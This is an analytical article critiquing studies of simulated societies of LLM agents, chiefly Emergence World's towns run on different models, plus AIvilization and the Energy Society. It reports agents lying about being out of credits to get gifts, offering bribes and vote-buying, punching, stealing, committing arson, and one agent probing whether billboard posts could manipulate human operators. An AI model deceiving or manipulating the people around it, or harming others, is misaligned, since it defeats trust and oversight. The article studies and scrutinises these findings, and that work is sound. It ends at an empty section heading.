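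The number of converts was still growing after two hours, as priests and converts travelled to other towns. But Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert if it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti", so even an agent that turned a priest down could qualify. Agents could move up this scale but not down, so the total could not fall. Converts preaching to others would be a good example of emergent behaviour, but the keyword counts show only that the topic spread.

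The researchers also tracked topics that no agent had been assigned to spread. Agents in Woodhaven often discussed eco-friendly projects, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. These differences may be emergent, although a town of 33 agents with random personalities could have included a few pranksters by chance. A language model extracted the topics from the agents' goals, and its list included "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which was an error pattern rather than a cultural trend.

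A better candidate for emergent behaviour comes from a routine test run. Yang told Mitchell that a colleague entered the game and found the ground covered in torches. Altera's staff traced the torches to some agents who could not find certain villagers and had gone to the mayor. The mayor proposed a search party. The mayor's son, a recent convert, combined the search party and a priest's religious event into a "pasta party", and persuaded others to plant torches so the lost villagers could find their way home.

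Yang calls this "completely emergent", because Altera had told the agents only to spread the religion or run the town. The religion and the mayor's leadership therefore came from Altera, but the torches seem to be emergent in the strict sense, since they were in no agent's instructions and several agents contributed to the plan. However, the evidence is a single anecdote that staff reconstructed afterwards, and Yang says that repeated runs turn out "pretty different".

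Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from scratch, because the agents run on models trained on human knowledge.

### AIvilization: a market with thousands of characters

AIvilization, an online world from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) and the company Bauhinia AI, offers far more data. It opened to the public in August 2025, and HKUST described it as an experiment with 100,000 agents over six weeks. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 28,107 records of characters' states and 555,402 records of market prices.

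Each character has limited energy, satiety and health. Working, studying and making goods use up energy and satiety, which the character restores by sleeping and eating. Each good has a fixed recipe. A transistor, for example, requires a copper ingot and an iron ingot, which require ore and other materials. Better housing lets a character store more energy and make more advanced goods.

Characters trade with an automated market maker, which is a pool of coins and goods. For each good, the number of units in the pool multiplied by the number of coins stays constant, and the current price is the number of coins divided by the number of units. If a pool holds 100 fish and 1,000 coins, a fish costs 10 coins. A character who then buys 20 fish pays 250 coins, because the pool must end up with 1,250 coins to keep the product constant (80 × 1,250 = 100 × 1,000). The price rises to 1,250 / 80, or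 about 15.6 coins.

Fan and colleagues found three patterns known from real markets in all 23 goods they analysed:

- Extreme price changes were much more common than in a normal distribution. The median excess kurtosis, which measures this and is 0 for a normal distribution, was 137.
- Large changes tended to follow large changes, with a median correlation of 0.186 between one five-minute period and the next.
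- Prices moved more when trading was heavier, with a median correlation of 0.436.

The third pattern follows almost directly from the formula, since the price moves only when someone trades, and a larger order moves it further. The other two could arise if a few characters place very large orders and trading comes in bursts. Comparing the agents with simple programs that trade at random would show how much the agents' reasoning contributes, but Fan and colleagues report no such comparison.

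Over the long term, apples became 184 times as expensive, while wood lost half its value. These changes did not simply follow the profit margins built into the recipes, so Fan and colleagues argue that trading determined the prices. They are probably right, but other rules shaped demand. For example, transistors and circuit boards both rose about tenfold in price. A character needs a transistor to qualify for a management job and a circuit board for a leadership job, and both goods are also used to make computer chips.

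### Inequality without social behaviour

In AIvilization, characters raise their education score by studying. Better jobs require a higher score, better housing and usually a particular good. For most jobs, the score must also be high relative to other characters' scores, and only about the top 6.5% can apply to be CEO. A mayor agent then chooses among eligible applicants.

Among 11,856 employed characters, education and wealth had a rank correlation of 0.648, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. Education accounted for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of wealth. The median cleaner owned 26,000 coins and the median CEO almost 8 million. Fan and colleagues say that the existence of this gradient "is designed", but they consider the process that sorts characters into lasting strata to be emergent.

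However, even sorting needs no social behaviour. In a simple example, four characters never meet, talk or trade. Each works eight hours a day and pays 800 coins for four hours of study, which adds 4 points to its education score. At the start of each day, it takes the best job, out of five, for which it has enough points. The minimum scores and hourly wages below come from AIvilization's catalogue, and the example leaves out food, housing, changing prices and competition for jobs.

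| Job | Minimum education | Hourly wage | Daily savings after study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 0 | 250 | 1,200 |
| Cashier | 78 | 301 | 1,608 |
| Teacher | 176 | 380 | 2,240 |
| Principal | 357 | 734 | 5,072 |
| CEO | 604 | 1,411 | 10,488 |

The characters are identical except that their players created them at different times. On the day a researcher takes a snapshot, they look like this:

| Days in the world | Education | Job | Wealth |
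|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | Cleaner | 12,000 |
| 50 | 200 | Teacher | 76,032 |
| 100 | 400 | Principal | 216,352 |
| 160 | 640 | CEO | 569,416 |

The oldest character is 47 times as rich as the youngest, and the rank correlation between education and wealth is exactly 1. The job rule and the different starting dates produce this whole pattern, even though it resembles a class system. The cleaner will be a CEO in five months, and no character has helped, excluded or imitated another.

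The real platform's relative requirements would make the strata last longer, because not everyone can be in the top 6.5%. Characters then affect one another's chances, but only through a rule that requires no social contact. The analysis of education and wealth also doesn't account for how long each character had existed, so some of the published correlation may have the same cause as the one in the example.

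The rules don't determine everything. Fan and colleagues profile a stock clerk with an education score of only 31 and more than 191 million coins, about 24 times the wealth of the median CEO. Agents can also differ in how much they study for reasons unrelated to their social lives, such as their planning software. In a separate experiment with 80 agents per version, agents with the full planner reached an average education score of 20.9, against 6.4 for a version that could not split its goal into parallel branches.

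### How much the players steered

People could also intervene throughout. According to The Decoder, players chose their agent's personality and career path, and could set long-term goals, give direct commands such as buying a good, or chat with the agent. HKUST (2025) promised participants a "life report" on their agent's fortune, work, skills and relationships. Players who wanted a good report therefore had a reason to make their agents study and earn.

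Fan and colleagues measured how steering by players affected the agents' written self-descriptions. They scored how much each description changed from one version to the next, with 0 for identical texts. The average score was about 0.76. It was only 0.003 higher when a player had sent any message between versions, and 0.008 higher after eight or more messages. These tiny differences are weak evidence of how steering affects the economy, because an agent can obey an order to study all week without changing how it describes its values. Nobody has reported what share of the studying or trading began with a player's request, so the published figures describe a society of people and agents together.

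### The Energy Society: donations under survival pressure

The Energy Society is much smaller but easier to interpret, because its researchers changed one thing at a time. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five agents on five small models into a world where thinking costs energy. Every token, or piece of text, that an agent generates uses some of its supply:

energy cost = 0.015 × *T* × √*S*

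Here *T* is the number of tokens and *S* is the size of the model in billions of parameters. A model with 4 billion parameters uses 60 units of energy to write 2,000 tokens, and a model with 9 billion uses 90. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down until another agent donates some.

Each run has up to 30 rounds. The agents first recommend actions to one another, and then each decides separately whether to attempt a job, donate or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same question share the reward. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own energy in the competitive condition and the total energy of all agents in the cooperative condition. Hansen and colleagues compared these goals in six versions of the world, running each combination five times.

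With the standard rules, agents in the competitive condition never donated. The cooperative goal changed this considerably:

| Model | Rounds active, competitive | Rounds active, cooperative | Share of actions spent donating, cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 23.8 | 29% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 28.8 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13% |
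| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 10.4 | 0% |

Nearly all donations went to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. Some of the smaller agents gave so much that they themselves shut down. The cooperative goal is close to an instruction to donate. The competitive agents could also donate but didn't, so the difference can be traced to the goal.

These donations were probably a poor way to maximise the group's energy. The agents' combined active time was about 112 rounds per run in the cooperative condition and 109 in the competitive one, so the donations mostly moved active time from smaller agents to larger ones. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for every unit it spent, so reviving it lost energy on average. The agents seem to have treated cooperation as a duty to rescue others. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra charge for larger models, no agent shut down and none donated,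 even with the cooperative goal.

Talking may have helped the agents divide up the work. Without the discussion phase, clashes in which several agents attempted the same job rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run in the competitive condition, and from 8.6 to 21.4 in the cooperative one. But agents also saved energy by not talking and stayed active longer, so there were more of them to clash. When the uniform token price allowed all five to survive, there were 19 to 20 clashes per run even with discussions.

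In another version, agents could pay 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn, so the agent lost a chance to earn. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total and only in the competitive condition, which shows that agents do not automatically use every harmful action available to them.

Subtler self-interest was more common. Competitive agents more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing something else for themselves, and some asked their rivals for donations. The harness prompted agents for recommendations but not for selfish ones, so the selfishness was largely unprompted. Some of the bad advice may have been error, since the models were small and Hansen and colleagues did not test what the agents expected their recommendations to achieve.

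## Emergence World: the same town run on different models

The Energy Society compared goals within one world, whereas Emergence AI, a start-up that builds AI agents for businesses, kept the goals the same and changed the model. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of one simulated town, each with the same ten characters, rules and starting resources. Four were single-model worlds, one each for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth was a mixed world that used all four models. Emergence AI planned each run for 15 days, but two towns died out within a week.

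Press coverage focused on crime. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, contrasted a stable, crime-free Claude town with a Grok town that had 183 crimes and went extinct within four days. Those figures match the company's. But the Claude town also had the most confirmed lies, and the Gemini town had about as much crime per agent per day as the Grok town without losing any residents.

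### How the town works

The town has more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station, and it follows New York's time and weather. Agents can read real news and search the internet. They act through more than 120 tools. About 30 are always available, such as walking, sending messages and writing a diary. About 40 more, including hugging and punching, become available when they seem relevant to the agent's recent reasoning. Up to 50 others depend on circumstances. For example, an agent can vote only at the town hall and file a complaint only at the police station. The harness enforces these conditions regardless of what an agent says.

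Each agent has three kinds of memory. The first is a record of events, much like Smallville's memory stream. The second is a diary in which the agent periodically writes summaries. The third stores a label for each relationship, such as "rival" or "best friend", a level of trust, and a history of recent contact.

Energy falls constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. To recharge, agents have to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements at Victory Arch, where its peers vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give credits to one another or steal them.

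Any agent can propose a law, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of an existing one. A proposal passes when 70% of all agents support it. The proposer counts as a supporter, so in a town of ten a proposal needs six more votes. A separate language-model agent, invisible to the residents, then carries out the decision. Each town starts with a five-article constitution, which the residents can extend.

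Punching, stealing and arson are illegal in the town, but Emergence AI gave the agents a ready-made tool for each, with a description that includes the prohibition. Most of the crimes were therefore actions the company had given the agents as options.

### What happened in the single-model towns

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's announcement of the study, *Emergence World*, and most of the proposal counts come from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. The approval figures are the share of individual votes in favour, though Gizmodo read them as the share of proposals that passed.

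| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Votes in favour | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 | no votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 63% | 15 |

Within a day, the Claude agents had passed laws creating a tax on inactive agents, a requirement that public research claims be testable, reputation scores and a market for credits. Flora proposed the tax, and her persona included instructions to push for taxes and make inaction expensive, although Akkil and colleagues call the lawmaking spontaneous.

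The agents in this town cast 332 votes, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat anything above 85% as rubber-stamping. The voting rules may have hidden some dissent, though. A proposal passes automatically with the sixth supporting vote, and the average was 5.7 votes per proposal, which suggests that voting usually stopped there. If so, three of the ten agents typically had no chance to object. Still, the agents who did vote opposed a proposal only about seven times. As in Smallville, it is hard to tell whether they were persuaded or just agreeable.

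The Claude agents' social life was also fairly uniform. Each of the ten agents could declare a relationship with any of the other nine, for 90 possible declarations. The Claude agents made 32, but used only 5 of the 20 available labels. The Gemini agents had the densest network of any town, with 43 declarations and 9 labels.

The Gemini town also had by far the most crimes in total, and the count was still rising when the run ended. Akkil and colleagues describe it as a "shared hallucination with sustained conflict", because its agents kept up elaborate stories that did not match the recorded state of the town. In its announcement, Emergence AI infers a fundamental trade-off between creativity and stability, since the town with the richest ideas was also the most violent. One town is very weak evidence for that, and the mixed town produced more public writing than the Gemini town (360 posts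 against 281) with about half as many crimes.

In the Grok town, the fighting started within hours. Blackbox, an intelligence specialist, punched Anchor, the conflict mediator, and said "Pay for that." Anchor punched back within the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over unpaid taxes and then stole Anchor's credits, and Anchor threatened her in return. Five agents had broken the law by the end of the first day. Such early crime doesn't fit the researchers' explanation, reported in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, that the agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct traits.

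The ten Grok agents committed 183 crimes in four days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Gemini town's rate over 15 days was also about 4.6, so crime alone can't explain why all the Grok agents died and all the Gemini agents survived.

Agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed only two crimes, mostly because they did so little. All of them died within seven days because, according to Emergence AI, they failed to take the actions they needed to survive. They made two proposals but voted on neither, and only one agent declared a relationship. Only 23.5% of the buildings were visited by at least three agents, compared with 88.2% in the Claude town.

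### Checking for lies against the credit ledger

The harness records thefts but doesn't mark which messages are lies, so Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash read all 70,489 actions from the five towns, in batches of 50, and flag possible deception. They then checked each flag against the credit ledger, the vote and proposal records, and the action log.

| Town | Flagged | Confirmed | Declared experiments | Not deception | Impossible to check |
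|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all 18 confirmed cases in the Claude town, an agent lied about having run out of credits. It would tell several neighbours in turn that it had none, was about to shut down and needed a credit, when the ledger showed that it still had some. The same kind of lie made up 7 of the confirmed cases in the mixed town, 3 in the Gemini town and all 4 in the Grok town. In one of the Grok town cases, Mira announced that she was dying and needed a credit when she had about 15.

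The ledger shows that such a statement was false, but deception also requires intent. The evidence for intent is fairly good here, because the harness puts an agent's current balance into its prompt. Some of the other confirmed cases are less convincing. In the mixed town, two seconds after a transfer of one credit failed, an agent named Genome told another agent that it had sent the credit, which could easily have been a mistake.

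The 11 remaining flags in the Claude town came from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see whether others would believe them. In one, Anvil told Spark to publish a false claim as a blog or billboard post. Akkil and colleagues leave these flags out of the total because the agents had declared the experiments and the town's laws rewarded such tests. The false claims still count as deception in the sense used here.

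The crime-free Claude town had the most confirmed lies, but the audit is poor evidence that its agents lied more than the others. It had ten living agents for the full 15 days, and its 18 cases amount to 1.2 a day, compared with 1 a day in the Grok town, where the population was dying. Many of the cases also come from the same episode, because one plea sent to five neighbours counts five times. Akkil and colleagues estimate that all 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. The audit is still good evidence that agents which never used the crime tools would lie for money.

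The counts are also probably too low. The classifier received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, so it would have missed many omissions and misleading hints. It may also have flagged too few actions in the Gemini town, since the classifier and that town's agents come from the same model family.

Without the second check, though, the flags would have been badly misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged one agent as lying when it complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and set a building on fire, but the logs showed that Anvil had done both. It also flagged honest offers to pay for votes as lies.

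Offers to buy votes or pay bribes were common but rarely resulted in a completed deal. The Grok agents alone made about 25 offers to buy votes and 5 offers of bribes to harm or pressure a third agent. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues confirmed two cases of vote-buying and no completed bribe. One case was in the Grok town, where Flora and Genome each voted for the other's proposal. The other, in the mixed town, is doubtful because the recipient returned the credits and said its vote was not for sale. In the attempted bribes, either the promised payment never arrived, the recipient returned it, or the target voted the other way. Proposing a corrupt deal seems to have been much easier for these agents than completing one, which requires two agents to remember the deal and keep it.

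### Arson, a removal vote and a missing resident in the mixed town

In the mixed town, Claude ran Kade and Lovely, GPT-5-mini ran Horizon and Spark, Grok ran Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, and Gemini ran Anchor, Flora and Mira. Akkil and colleagues compare each model's rate of offences, as a share of all its actions, with the rate in its own town:

| Model | Offences in the mixed town | Rate in the mixed town | Rate in its own town |
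|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 219 | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10 | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 0.04% | 0% |

Flora and Mira committed 216 of these 237 offences, or 91%. Anchor ran on the same model in the same town and committed three. The Gemini average therefore does not describe any of its three agents very well, and knowing the model is not enough to predict what an individual agent will do.

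Mira's removal became one of the best-known episodes of the study. According to Emergence AI, she cast the deciding vote for it herself after governance and her relationships had broken down. She wrote in her diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Of the five reported runs, only the mixed town fits this account, because the Claude and Gemini towns lost nobody, the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, and the Grok town lasted only days.

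Emergence AI presents the vote as voluntary self-termination, which leaves out the other voters. Mira's vote could be decisive only if other residents had already cast all but one of the votes needed to remove her, and she had committed 102 offences against them and their town. The agents were given the removal procedure, but several had to agree to use it against a prolific offender, which makes that decision a reasonable example of emergent behaviour. Mira's own vote is harder to classify. Her persona did not call for it, but a model trained on many stories with tragic endings could well have produced both the vote and the diary entry.

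By the end, only three residents were alive, and they were preparing to welcome a fourth. The town had proposed a new agent called Lux v1.07, and the administrator agent had marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days on a welcome protocol, a law to preserve the town's history and an open letter to Lux. Kade and Lovely signed the letter, which argued that a fourth member would improve the group's fault tolerance. This matches a computer science result that, under standard assumptions, a group needs at least four members to reach agreement when one of them behaves arbitrarily.

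The Lux project is probably the clearest emergent behaviour in the study, because no persona mentions Lux and the project involved several agents over several days. The case also shows a weakness in the audit. Akkil and colleagues count an agent's claim about Lux as confirmed misinformation because no such resident existed, but the town's official records implied that one did, so the agent may have been sincere.

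Lovely also wrote a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions. It related the agents' aggression to their scientific output and made four predictions, with probabilities, for later scoring. Akkil and colleagues see the analysis as part of a "self-organized two-agent research program" because it cites earlier papers from the town, including one by Kade. A single citation is limited evidence of such a program. Lovely also used 47 actions to lay bricks for a monument to the dead, but her persona told her to preserve the town's history and create rituals.

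### Did the agents adopt their neighbours' norms?

Akkil and colleagues argue, based on the mixed town, that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. They call the resulting change normative drift. Grok's agents supposedly behaved better among more peaceful neighbours, while Claude's behaved worse among violent ones. Emergence AI puts it more strongly in its announcement, suggesting that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

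Grok's fall from 4.6% to 0.4% is too large to dismiss as chance. At the old rate, its agents would have committed about 105 offences in their 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. However, the characters Grok ran changed along with their neighbours. The 4.6% is an average over all ten characters in the Grok town, including Flora and Anchor, who were heavily involved in the early fighting. In the mixed town, Grok ran only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox. A fair comparison would use the same three characters in both towns, and Akkil and colleagues don't report one. They do report that Kade's offence rate was 3.6% on Grok and 0.07% on Claude, which suggests that the model matters for a given role but doesn't show whether Grok's agents changed their behaviour.

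Blackbox committed nine of the ten offences by Grok agents in the mixed town and had also thrown the first punch in the Grok town, so its behaviour seems not to have reformed. The other two Grok agents may have fought less because fewer neighbours hit back. In the Grok town, one punch could set off a chain of retaliation among agents that all reacted in similar ways. A calmer neighbour would break that chain even if no agent had learned a norm.

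The evidence about Claude comes from one episode. On the tenth day, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade, a Claude agent, threatened her and then stole from her twice. Emergence AI writes that "Claude-based agents" adopted intimidation and theft, but Lovely, another Claude agent, committed no offences.

Kade's three offences came in 4,122 actions, compared with none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Suppose Kade's underlying rate was the same in both places, and each action was independent of the others. The expected number of offences in the Claude town would then be

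1,826 × (3 / 4,122) ≈ 1.33

and the probability of seeing none would be e^(−1.33), or about 26%. On these numbers, Kade's clean record in the Claude town could easily be luck. The other nine Claude agents had clean records too, which makes luck less likely if the three offences really were independent. They plainly weren't, because they had the same culprit, the same victim and the same cause. It is more sensible to count them as one event, and one event can't establish a change in behaviour.

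The details also fit retaliation better than drift. Kade targeted only the arsonist and committed no further offences after the first thefts. An agent that had absorbed the town's norms would presumably have robbed neighbours who had done nothing to it, or kept offending. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so how Kade would have reacted there is unknown. Akkil and colleagues say their platform can simulate a single rogue agent, so they could test this by adding an arsonist to an otherwise peaceful Claude town.

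Claude's agents may have lied less in the mixed town than in the Claude town. The audit confirmed 18 deceptions in the Claude town. In the mixed town it confirmed 12, attributing 10 to Gemini's agents and none to the two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely. If the other agents had corrupted Kade and Lovely, one might have expected them to lie more. These numbers are also small, and the Claude town had five times as many Claude agents, so they are weak evidence that Claude's behaviour improved, though about as strong as the evidence that it declined.

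Akkil and colleagues also cite the mixed town's crime curve, which rose steeply and then levelled off, as evidence of drift. They suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents died, which is when crime levelled off, according to Emergence AI's announcement. Mira, who was voted out, had been responsible for 43% of the offences. The explanations from norms are also suspiciously flexible. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's improvement to the mixed town's "low-violation majority", but a little later they praise Claude's agents for their research amid a "high-violation majority".

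Normative drift is still possible. Agents read what their neighbours say and do, and this probably affects them at times. But the results from the mixed town don't separate the influence of norms from differences in role, provocation and death.

### One run per town and several sets of numbers

Emergence AI ran each version of the town several times and reports that the overall outcome was consistent, but it published figures from only one run of each. It doesn't say how many runs there were or how much the results varied. The gap between no crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town is probably too large to be chance, especially if other runs looked similar. Smaller differences, such as 12 new articles against 15, mean very little. The suggestion that a town's first week could predict its fate also means very little, because five towns are too few to test a forecasting method and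 two of them had already died by the end of that week.

Several of the counts disagree:

- The announcement gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the offences in the paper's breakdown by agent add up to 237. The project's GitHub page, also titled Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in its crime indicator, which might explain the gap. But the paper's breakdown seems to include intimidation too, at least in Kade's case, although Akkil and colleagues say it covers only punches, thefts and arson.
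- Flora set 28 fires according to the same breakdown and 56 according to an appendix. One figure is exactly double the other, which may point to double counting. However, Kade accused her of burning 27 buildings by day 10, and the appendix has her burning 12 more on day 12. If both are right, 28 is too low.
- For the Grok town, Emergence AI reports 183 crimes, and ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026) reports 204.

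The contrast between the Claude and Gemini towns holds despite these discrepancies. The discrepancies matter more for normative drift, where the evidence against Claude consists of only three offences, one of which falls outside the paper's definition.

The choice of models also limits how far the results generalise. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper versions to save money and describe them as matched by price tier. The match is loose, because Sonnet is Anthropic's middle tier and Anthropic also sells a smaller model, Haiku. The Grok agents ran on a version without extended reasoning. Some of the Claude town's success may therefore come from a stronger model rather than anything distinctive about Claude's values. Emergence AI has announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. It concludes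 that agents need "formally verified safety architectures", which, as Gizmodo points out, it sells.

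## What the Emergence World prompts asked the agents to do

Most accounts of the Grok town present the violence as the agents' own idea. In *Five Identical Worlds, One Swapped Model* (2026), a recorded discussion of the study, the hosts describe a town that "murdered itself into extinction" and agree that nobody told the agents to do it. On the project's GitHub page, Akkil and colleagues themselves advertise a world with "no scripts".

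In the prompts, which the researchers reproduce in an appendix to their paper, Emergence AI told every agent that punching could raise its influence. It also told one agent to use "physical confrontations" as part of its job. None of the prompts contains an order to break the law.

### A need that punching could fill

The harness rebuilds each agent's system prompt at every turn. Much of the text is the same for all ten agents, and the rest covers the agent's persona, memories, relationships and surroundings. One block lists four needs (knowledge, self-care, energy and influence), each on a scale from 0 to 100. Only energy has a stated penalty. The prompt includes a warning in capitals that the agent will die if its energy reaches zero.

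Agents could raise their influence by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post or using the town's billboard. They could also "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence states that physical violence is criminal, which contradicts the suggestion to punch.

The peaceful civic options took more work than punching a neighbour, who only had to be within reach. A proposal needed six votes besides the proposer's, and a reviewing agent rejected blog posts that were too short, poorly written or missing a picture. Hugging was as easy as punching, though, and an agent short of influence never had to hit anyone.

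The ban is also narrower than the list. Akkil and colleagues count a threat as one of Kade's three offences in the mixed town, but a threat isn't clearly "physical violence", and the appendix contains no other rule against intimidation.

The appendix later quotes the influence passage again as evidence that the agents had been warned. It describes the quotation as verbatim but leaves out the bracketed list of actions. The omission may be an editing slip, but anyone who reads only the second version will not learn that the prompt listed punching.

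Another block, headed "BIAS TOWARD ACTION", warns agents that they lose energy and influence through empty talk and passive observation. It also urges them to use physical interactions and to show strong feelings through physical action. An angry agent could take this as encouragement to hit someone, but the examples are hugging, kissing and flirting, so it is weaker evidence than the influence passage. The town's constitution also favours action, and its third article says that "only state-changes in the world environment constitute Action", a definition that includes burning down a library.

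### How the prompt presented theft and arson

The prompt section on money lists stealing alongside earning, spending and giving, but describes theft as illegal, risky and "not recommended". According to the tool's description, a thief takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and automatically runs home to hide, but the victim and any witnesses will know who did it. Recharging costs credits, so stealing could help an agent survive.

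Survival doesn't explain much of the other crime, although Live Science's headline said that agents "resorted to crime" to survive. In the paper's breakdown of the mixed town, only 24 of the 237 offences were thefts. The rest were 158 acts of violence and 55 of arson, which earned the offender no credits.

The ban on arson appears only in the description of the arson tool, which calls arson an extreme criminal act and tells the agent to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This is meant as a restriction, but it also supplies three motives for using the tool. The words "your character" encourage the model to reason about what a fictional character would do, and an agent whose home has just burned down has an obvious reason to want revenge.

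Akkil and colleagues say the crime tools exist "to create genuine moral dilemmas". This is a reasonable aim, since agents with no means of doing harm can't show restraint. It fits less well with their conclusion in Emergence AI's announcement that agents sometimes found ways to "circumvent or violate intended guardrails". The agents who punched and stole violated a rule, but they had nothing to circumvent, because the harness checked that the target was close enough and then carried out the crime. The paper describes a prohibition in a prompt as a soft constraint, which works only to the extent that training makes the model comply.

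### Anchor, Flora, Mira and Blackbox

Four of the ten personas bear directly on the conflicts. The descriptions on the project's GitHub page are milder than the instructions the agents received:

| Agent and role | Instructions in the prompt | Public description |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor, conflict mediator | "Manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations | Sparks honest debate and challenges complacency |
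| Flora, resource strategist | Make inaction expensive, and use resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals" | Shapes economic incentives and tracks resources |
| Mira, behaviour analyst | Set up trust tests, "spread strategic information" and engineer encounters | Designs social experiments to understand agents |
| Blackbox, intelligence specialist | Trade, expose or "weaponize" information, and "take what you can" | Gathers intelligence and uncovers hidden patterns |

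Anchor's title is "conflict mediator", but its instructions are to start conflicts, challenge others in public and treat complacency as the enemy.

The first fights in the Grok town follow these texts closely. Anchor shouted "punch the complacency out!" as it hit back at Blackbox. When Flora made a threat over unpaid taxes, she also complained of stagnant pitches, and her persona includes an instruction to track who is stagnating. Both agents seem to have been acting out their roles. Anchor's punch followed an instruction in its prompt, even though another part of the same prompt outlawed it.

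*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports on a rebuilt version of the town with a newer Grok model and altered rules. In one set of runs, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90%), though results varied widely between runs with identical rules.

Mira's job was to run experiments that influence the behaviour of other agents. According to Emergence AI's announcement, she began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects too, and tested whether billboard posts could manipulate them. The company presents this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that it "did not explicitly program", though only her decision to include humans was unrequested.

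The same applies to much of the admirable behaviour. The prompt describes Town Hall debates and billboard posts as civic duties, and under the constitution, staying silent violates them. It also encourages agents to propose new tools and persuade others to support them. The instructions therefore called for the Claude town's busy political life at least as directly as they called for the Grok town's violence.

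### Was lying against the rules?

Akkil and colleagues write that every agent received explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and the hoarding of resources. Angelo repeated that deception was banned. The prompt passages reproduced in the appendix prohibit only violence and theft, and the tool descriptions add arson, but neither bans lying.

The paper also names the constitution as a source of the prohibitions, but its five original articles don't mention violence, theft, arson or deception. They cover amendments, civic participation, contributions to the town, changes of identity and the credit economy. The closest rule to one about honesty requires agents to provide evidence for claims of discovery or progress. Elsewhere, Akkil and colleagues classify deception as a "soft violation", which they define as breaking no explicit rule. This definition fits the published prompts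 better than their statement that deception was prohibited. The appendix omits the personality traits that the harness also inserts. These could conceivably include a ban, although they would be a strange place for a rule meant for every agent.

The Claude agents broke no published rule when they falsely claimed to have no credits, but nobody had suggested the lie to them either. The prompt gave them a reason to want credits and a way to receive gifts, and no persona includes pretending to be poor. Mira's and Blackbox's instructions come close to inviting manipulation, so a lie by either of them is harder to classify, but most of the other lies look unrequested. The prompts therefore probably did less to script the lies in the peaceful town than the punches in the violent one.

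### What killed the Grok agents

Under the rules in the Emergence World paper, an agent dies only when its energy runs out or when the residents vote to remove it, so the agents in the Grok town could not have beaten one another to death. Headlines have obscured this by mentioning the violence and the extinction together. IFLScience's headline, for example, described an extremely violent crime spree before the society collapsed.

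Akkil and colleagues don't give a cause for each death. Most or all of the Grok agents presumably ran out of energy, since the researchers would surely have reported it if a town had killed all ten of its residents by vote.

Crime could have contributed indirectly. A robbed agent might be unable to pay for a recharge, and a fire could shut an agent out of its home, where it recharges, for four hours. Feuds also use up turns that an agent could spend earning credits or going home. The appendix lists a punch as damaging its target but doesn't explain what the damage does.

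However, crime probably wasn't the main cause of the deaths, since the Gemini town had a similar crime rate and no deaths. Nor had anyone in the Grok town robbed Mira of the means to survive. She falsely pleaded for a credit when she could easily afford to recharge, but she never did.

The rules and the available evidence better fit a less exciting account of the Grok town, in which the agents fought a lot over four days and then ran out of energy. On this account, the town ended because its agents failed to manage a basic resource, much like the GPT-5-mini town.

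### The same prompt in a peaceful town

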